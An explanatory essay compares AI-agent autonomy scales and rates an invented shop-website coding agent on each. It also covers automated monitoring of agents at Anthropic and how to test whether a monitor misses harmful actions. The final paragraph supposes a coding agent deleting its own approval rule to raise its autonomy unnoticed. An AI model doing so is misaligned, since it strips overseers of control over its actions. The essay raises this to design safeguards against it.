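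In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI described an "automated research intern" as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It announced that by its own measurements it had reached this goal. According to Help Net Security's report that month, people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. On Epoch AI's scale such work could be AL3 or AL4, depending on how much they intervened. Anthropic's claim concerns a share of all its research, while OpenAI's concerns the length of task that one system can handle, so comparing them doesn't show which company has automated more. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

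Other proposals use neither levels nor task lengths. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies and outside bodies track several quantities together, including how much of the research budget goes to capital and whether oversight keeps up. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes comparing companies by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, OpenAI's models went from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then below 0.8. Measuring perplexity doesn't require judging who did what, but OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which value, so a safety rule based on perplexity would need another way to set its threshold.

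### Choosing safeguards by level

Companies that deploy agents can use autonomy levels to decide quickly what safeguards each agent needs. In January 2026 Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposed six levels deliberately modeled on the form of the SAE scale. Reavis (2026), *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, describes them as an invitation to discuss and not a finished standard. The third column below applies them to an invented agent that pays a company's invoices.

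| Level | Arrangement | Paying invoices | Who might authorize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI informs, people act | Lists what is due | Not specified |
| 1 | A person approves each action | Asks before every payment | Business owner |
| 2 | A person approves a plan or batch | Pays a list that a clerk approved | Manager and security team |
| 3 | The AI acts within limits and refers other cases to people | Pays up to $1,000, asks about larger sums | Formal review board |
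| 4 | The AI acts across a broad scope while people watch for anomalies | Pays everything, and a clerk looks for odd payments | Executives, who document that they accept the risk |
| 5 | The AI sets its own goals | Decides what the company buys | Nobody at present |

These levels describe how much an agent may do, and Reavis insisted that software must enforce them. A rule that an agent may change only test systems offers no protection if the agent can also reach live ones. He also noted that a level does not measure risk, since Level 3 authority over reversible edits is much safer than Level 3 authority over payments, and he suggested setting limits for each kind of action.

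Reavis's scale copies the form of the SAE driving scale, but a person who must watch the machine and step in when it errs is at Level 2 on the SAE scale and Level 4 on Reavis's. A manager who knows the driving levels could therefore easily misjudge how much supervision a Level 4 agent needs. Reavis praised the SAE levels as a vocabulary that consumers understand, but surveys of car buyers contradict this.

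Reavis also considered letting an agent drop from Level 3 to Level 1 when something looks wrong. That would stop it from acting alone, but a clerk would suddenly have to approve a queue of payments during an incident, which is the out-of-the-loop problem again. He left open how an auditor could verify that an agent operates at its claimed level.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026, uses the five user roles, from operator to observer, as one input to a risk rating. The person who fills in the assessment chooses the agent's level. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high. The assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how sensitive its data are, whether people can undo its actions and how far the damage could spread. The rules then put it in a tier:

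- Low, if every dimension scores 1. The agent needs documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs.
- Medium, if the highest score is 2. Controls include limits on behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring.
- High, if any dimension scores 3 or the agent is at Level 5. Controls include validation by a third party.

The rules also raise an agent to medium if its average score is at least 1.5, but this never changes the result, since such an average requires at least one score of 2. Using the worst score prevents an average from hiding a serious danger, which was a weakness of ALFUS. It also makes the autonomy level less important than it looks. An assistant that summarizes patient records when a doctor asks is at Level 1 but handles regulated data, and an agent that collects public news all day with nobody able to intervene is at Level 5, so both go into the high tier. Levels 3 and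 4 affect only borderline cases between low and medium. The boundary between Levels 4 and 5 matters most, and a single required approval can put two otherwise identical agents on opposite sides of it, a problem that Feng and colleagues had raised about yes-or-no tests.

### How people supervise agents in practice

A level may require a person to approve actions, but users can often turn the approvals off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's study of its programming agent Claude Code, reports that new users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. On Reavis's scale, that could take an agent from Level 1 to Level 3 or 4 without going through a review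 board.

Experienced users may interrupt more because they pay closer attention, or because an agent left to run makes more mistakes for them to catch. The study counted interruptions, so finding out how many mistakes people missed would require a separate check of the finished work.

The longest stretches of work also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause and that existing ones could handle more autonomy than users gave them. Anthropic's Economic Index report found that automated use, where people delegate a task instead of working through it with the model, dominates traffic from businesses' own software but not from the Claude.ai chat service.

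Inside Anthropic, software does most of the checking of AI agents' work. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, and a monitoring program examined every action before it took effect. Mint reports that the program blocked about one decision in 47,000, out of more than a billion. A separate system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. So when Anthropic rates a task as AL4, with a person supervising, that person may be approving the result while a program checks the steps.

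Using software to check agents' actions is a reasonable answer to Bainbridge's point that people can't keep up with a fast computer's decisions. But a low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor often misses harmful actions. Evaluators could distinguish these possibilities by planting known harmful actions among the ordinary ones and counting how many the monitor stops.

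## One AI coding agent rated on every scale

The scales are easiest to compare when they all rate the same machine. A coding agent, which writes and tests software, is a good choice because many people already work with one. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. It also reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

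### The agent and its night's work

The agent in this invented example maintains the website of an online shop.

- **Model:** it writes code better than most professional programmers, but not as well as the best tenth.
- **Permissions:** it may edit any file and run any test without asking. Software makes it wait for a person's approval before it releases a new version to customers.
- **Environment:** it works on a copy of the website in a container, which separates it from the live site and the internet.

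At six in the evening a developer asks an AI coding agent to make the checkout page load faster, then goes home. The agent finds a slow database query, tries three fixes, discards one that fails a test, and picks the faster of the other two. By two in the morning it has changed 1,400 lines in eleven files and is waiting for approval. At nine the developer reads its summary, looks through the changes and approves the release. Other staff then watch the live site and can restore the old version.

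### Seven sets of ratings

On the 1978 scale a rater has to pick a decision, and the night contains at least four.

| Decision | Who does what | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Which job to do | The developer chooses without help | 1 |
| Which repair to use | The agent chooses and reports its choice in the summary | 7 |
| How to change each file | The agent decides, and the developer can look up the details in a log | 8 |
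| Whether to release | The agent proposes the release and carries it out if the developer approves | 5 |

As with the robot's footsteps, no level fits a developer who rewrites one of the eleven files and approves the rest.

The four-stage model needs two profiles, one for writing code and one for the release. While the agent writes code, it gathers information, interprets it, chooses and acts with hardly any help, so it rates high on every stage. For the release, it rates 5 on the decision stage and high on the other three. This keeps a person involved in the risky decision, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised. A weak point is that the developer's decision relies on information the agent gathered and interpreted.

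The Autonomous Control Levels give no valid rating for the agent because they describe aircraft. The closest match is level 4, where a drone replans when something goes wrong, as the agent did after the failed test. Other entries for that level, such as the distance to other aircraft, don't apply to software. Level 5 and above require a group, so a lone agent could not rate higher however much it improved.

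The ALFUS group wrote its metrics for robots, but several of them also apply to the coding agent. The agent planned several layers of subtasks by itself, so mission complexity is in the middle of the scale. Nothing in the container changes unless the agent changes it, so environmental complexity is low. The developer spent five minutes on the request and 19 on the review, or 5 percent of an eight-hour job, which puts human independence near the top. If the evaluator counts the seven-hour wait as part of the mission, the share falls to 2.7 percent, so a longer wait makes the agent look more independent. The solution ratio can't be calculated, because nobody can count the possible edits to a program.

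The SAE questions about steering and speed have no counterpart for a coding agent, but the other three do. While writing code, the agent watches for problems and responds to them. It also performs the fallback, since it can discard a bad change and return to the last working version. It does this only in the container, so by analogy it is at Level 4. The release is closer to Level 2, because staff have to watch the live site and undo any damage. The developer's approval affects neither rating, because it is like agreeing to set off, which SAE doesn't count as driving.

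The container serves as the agent's operational design domain. Most agents have no such clear boundary. Sean Falconer of the software vendor Confluent asked in VentureBeat what the "road" is for an agent that can use the whole internet, where websites change overnight. He considered this one of the biggest unsolved problems and recommended giving agents bounded problems with a limited set of tools, data and actions.

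On the performance scale of Morris and colleagues, the coding agent is a Competent Narrow AI. They rate what a system could do, not how people deploy it, so the approval rule and the container don't affect the rating. On their autonomy scale, the agent could be placed at two levels. It started only when the developer asked, and Morris and colleagues list programming with a code-generating model under Level 2, Consultant. But it then ran the project for eight hours while the developer was at home, which fits Level 4, Expert, better.

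Feng and colleagues would probably put the agent at Level 4, with the developer as an approver, since it stops only before a consequential action or when it can't continue. The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is not obvious, because they put Devin at Level 4 and the coding agents from GitHub Copilot and Replit at Level 3. The developer can also rewrite any file in the morning, which is a Level 2 power.

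### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the company makes one of these changes and leaves everything else as it was:

- **Permissions:** it removes the approval rule, so the agent releases its work at two in the morning and mentions this in the summary.
- **Environment:** it moves the agent from the container to the server that runs the live site, and keeps the approval rule.
- **Model:** it installs a model that writes code better than 90 percent of professional programmers.

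| Scale | Original rating | No approval rule | Live server | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of 1978 | 1, 7, 8 and 5 | Release rises from 5 to 7 | Release rises from 5 to 8 in practice | Same |
| Four-stage model | High on all rows, except 5 for the release decision | Release decision rises to 7 | Release decision rises to 8 in practice | Same |
| Autonomous Control Levels | None; closest match 4 | Same | Same | Same |
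| ALFUS axes | Mission middle, environment low, independence near the top | Independence rises | Environment rises, if the agent copes | Mission rises, if it takes on harder jobs |
| SAE levels, by analogy | Writing 4, release 2 | Same | Writing falls to 3 or 2 | Same |
| Levels of AGI | Competent; autonomy 2 or 4 | Autonomy may rise to 5 | Same | Performance rises to Expert |
| Five user roles | 4 | 4 or 5 | 4 on paper | Same by design |

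Removing the approval rule is probably the most dangerous of the three changes, but it may not change the user's role. If the agent still stops when it needs a password, the developer is still an approver, at Level 4. The level would rise to 5 only if the developer could do nothing but read the log and switch the agent off.

On the live server, the approval rule is still in the settings but has no effect, because customers see each change as soon as the agent saves the file and there is no separate release to approve. A rater going by the settings would still give the release a 5. The SAE rating for writing code falls because the agent can no longer undo its mistakes before they do harm. It becomes Level 3 if staff only have to respond to alarms, and Level 2 if they have to watch all the time.

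The better model leaves most of the ratings unchanged, because those scales grade an arrangement between person and machine. ALFUS is the only scale on which all three changes alter the rating, each on a different axis. None of them alters the rating on the Autonomous Control Levels.

### Two published comparisons as a check

In *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues defined five levels of autonomy for software work and matched them to the 1978 scale. The levels depend on whether an AI may carry out a task, split it into subtasks, start new tasks, and reorganise the team.

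| Level | What the AI may do | Matching levels of 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, passive tool | None of the four | 1 |
| AL1, suggestive assistant | Make suggestions only | 2 to 4 |
| AL2, delegated executor | Carry out assigned tasks | 5 to 6 |
| AL3, proactive actor | Also split tasks and start new ones | 6 to 7 |
| AL4, autonomous orchestrator | Also reorganise the team | 8 to 10 |

Hasan and colleagues derive the level from the task, the context and how the team works together, so one agent can have several levels. In a tool for writing software requirements, the agents playing developer and tester were at AL1 while they advised another agent. They rose to AL2 when each produced its own ranking of the requirements.

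The coding agent fits AL3 while it writes code, which corresponds to 6 or 7 on the 1978 scale, and its choice of a repair rates 7. It releases the work within set limits, so that task fits AL2, which corresponds to 5 or 6, and the release rates 5. The scales don't match for the file edits, which rate 8. That corresponds to AL4, although the agent can't reorganise anything. The edits rate 8 only because their details stay in a log, and the 1978 scale, unlike Hasan and colleagues' levels, takes reporting into account. The company could bring them down to 7 by listing every edit in the summary.

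The table is also doubtful at the top. AL4 keeps human oversight, but its range includes level 10, at which the computer ignores the person. Hasan and colleagues may have made this match because they mistakenly describe level 10 as a computer that informs the person only if it decides to, which is level 9 in the usual list.

AL3 has a gap too. Hasan and colleagues define starting new tasks as acting without an outside trigger, but the AI in their description of AL3 starts only subtasks of work that somebody assigned. The coding agent meets the description but not the definition, so a strict rater would find it too independent for AL2 and not independent enough for AL3. Epoch AI's scale also uses the label AL4, for work that an AI leads while a person supervises. The coding agent's night would rate AL4 on that scale and AL3 on Hasan and colleagues' scale.

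Cihon and colleagues printed five scales side by side, in rows numbered 0 to 5. In the column that grades human oversight, writing code belongs in row 4, where the AI acts and then informs the person, and the release belongs in row 2, where the person approves the action. Another column, from the agent-building framework LangChain, grades how freely the software chooses its actions. The coding agent belongs in row 5 of that column because it can write any action it needs. The same row number can mean different things in different columns. Row 2 is human approval on the oversight scale, but on the scale for cars it is partial automation (SAE Level 2), where the driver has to watch the road and approves nothing in advance.

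### How the scales differ in design

| Scale | Unit rated | Ability or role | Dimensions | Treatment of context | Use of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of 1978 | One decision | Role | One | None | Describing a designer's options |
| Four-stage model | Each type of function | Role | Four | Helps in choosing a level | Deciding how much to automate |
| Autonomous Control Levels | An aircraft or group | Ability | One, under four headings | Written into the levels | Research targets, then forecasts |
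| ALFUS | A system on a mission | Ability, within the independence people allow | Three | Two of the three axes | Specifying and comparing robots |
| SAE levels | A driving feature in use | Role, as the maker intends it | One | Stated separately, as a design domain | Vocabulary and regulation |
| Levels of AGI, performance | An AI system | Ability | Two, performance and breadth | None | Tracking progress |
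| Levels of AGI, autonomy | A way of working with an AI | Role | One | None | Assessing risks |
| Five user roles | An agent with given tools | Role | One | Stated on the certificate | Design and certification |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A whole agent | Both | Four | Part of the efficacy rating | Matching oversight to the agent |
| Cihon and colleagues | An application's code | Role and permitted actions | Five | One of the five attributes | Cheap checks on many agents |
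| Epoch AI | A research task | Both | One per task | None | Tracking automation |
| Reavis | An agent or kind of action | Permission | One | Limits for each kind of action | Authorizing agents |
| Hasan and colleagues | An AI's part in one task | Permission | One, from four powers | An input without a formula | Designing teams |

### Old weaknesses in the new scales

Some of the AI scales mix ability with permission. On Epoch AI's scale, a task can stay at AL4 because the AI can't finish it unsupervised or because a researcher insists on checking it. On the scale in *Agents of Chaos*, an L3 agent must judge for itself when to hand over, rather than just get stuck and wait. The coding agent waited at two in the morning because software forced it to, so the wait isn't evidence that it belongs at L3. Morris and colleagues and Feng and colleagues separate ability from permission, so someone has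 to test what the agent can do as well as describe what it is allowed to do. Reavis grades only permission, which takes less work, but an excellent agent and a very poor one can both be at his Level 1.

Several AI scales also give a whole system one number, including the five user roles and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* when it uses them. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* rates an agent by its weakest area. That is cautious for ability but not for permission, where a cautious rating would use the highest number. The lowest of the coding agent's four ratings on the 1978 scale is a 1, for the choice of job, and reporting only that rating would hide everything the agent does unsupervised.

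Epoch AI and Hasan and colleagues avoid the problem by rating tasks, which takes a lot of work. For its index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 records and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Few organizations could rate so many tasks by hand, and those that use a model, as Anthropic did, then have to check the model.

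Morris and colleagues and Feng and colleagues leave context out of their level numbers, which is why moving the coding agent to the live server changed neither. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Cihon and colleagues, and the TrustX framework include it, so their ratings can go out of date whenever somebody connects a new tool. It can also be hard to see where an agent's environment ends. Cihon and colleagues found that an agent inside a protected environment may sometimes reach beyond it by calling other systems. Hasan and colleagues make context one of the inputs to their level but leave how it counts to later work.

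The most serious weakness is relying on a person to watch or check. The developer looked through 1,400 lines in 19 minutes, about 74 lines a minute, which is too fast to follow the logic of unfamiliar code. Yet an approver at Level 4 on the scale of user roles, a supervisor at Epoch AI's AL4 and a clerk at Reavis's Level 4 all have to catch mistakes in work they didn't do. Reviewers face pressure to check faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. Users may also not know when to step in. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when an agent needed a person to take over.

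None of the AI scales fully avoids this, but Reavis's Level 3 relies less on attention because software limits what the agent may do. The shop could let the agent release a change to 1 percent of its customers, and have a program restore the old version if more orders than usual fail. Somebody then has to foresee each kind of failure, because an alarm that counts failed orders would not detect a checkout page that loads quickly but charges the wrong price.

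A numbered scale also encourages people to see the highest level as the goal. VentureBeat describes a scale from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gives an agent up to four stars. An agent earns the fourth, "fully autonomous", if it can write and run new code. The coding agent therefore gets four stars even though it has to ask before every release. Most people know stars as a measure of quality, but a developer could gain one by replacing well-tested tools with code the agent writes itself, which might make the product worse. Feng and colleagues state that more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent, but their levels still run from 1 to 5. Cihon and colleagues' five separate attributes are harder to read as a ranking, but they are also harder to summarize in a headline.

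Averaging levels is a mistake. The coding agent's four ratings on the 1978 scale average 5.25, which suggests a machine that waits for approval before it acts, but the agent waited only once, after changing eleven files without asking. Anthropic's 26 percent is sounder because it only counts tasks that reach a level, though it still depends on how the company divides its work into tasks and weights them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel refuse to combine their four ratings, so they often can't say which of two agents needs more oversight.

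### Agents that supervise agents

The older scales assumed that the supervisor was a person. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI, which can make their levels misleading. Suppose the developer gives the checkout job to a lead agent, which directs every step of the coding agent's work and approves every edit. The lead agent is now the coding agent's user, so the coding agent's level falls from 4 to 1, the lowest, although no person takes part in any step. A reader would need the level of every agent in the chain to discover that no person is involved. The 1978 scale works better here because its levels refer to a person. The edits stay at 8, and if the lead agent also approves the release, that decision rises from 5 to 7.

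Hasan and colleagues treat people and AI systems as the same kind of participant, but a designer using their method can at least specify that a decision needs human approval rather than a vote among agents.

A supervising agent can read all 1,400 lines at any hour without getting bored, but if it runs on the same model as the coding agent, it may overlook the same mistakes. None of the scales rates how independent a supervisor is of the system it supervises, which was hardly an issue when a human pilot was watching an autopilot.

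Coding agents also raise a problem that drones and cars mostly did not, because their job is to change software. If the shop keeps its approval rule in a file the agent is allowed to edit, the agent could delete the rule and raise its own autonomy level. Any autonomy certificate would then be out of date, but nobody would know until someone inspected the settings. The shop can prevent this by keeping the rule on a system the agent cannot reach.
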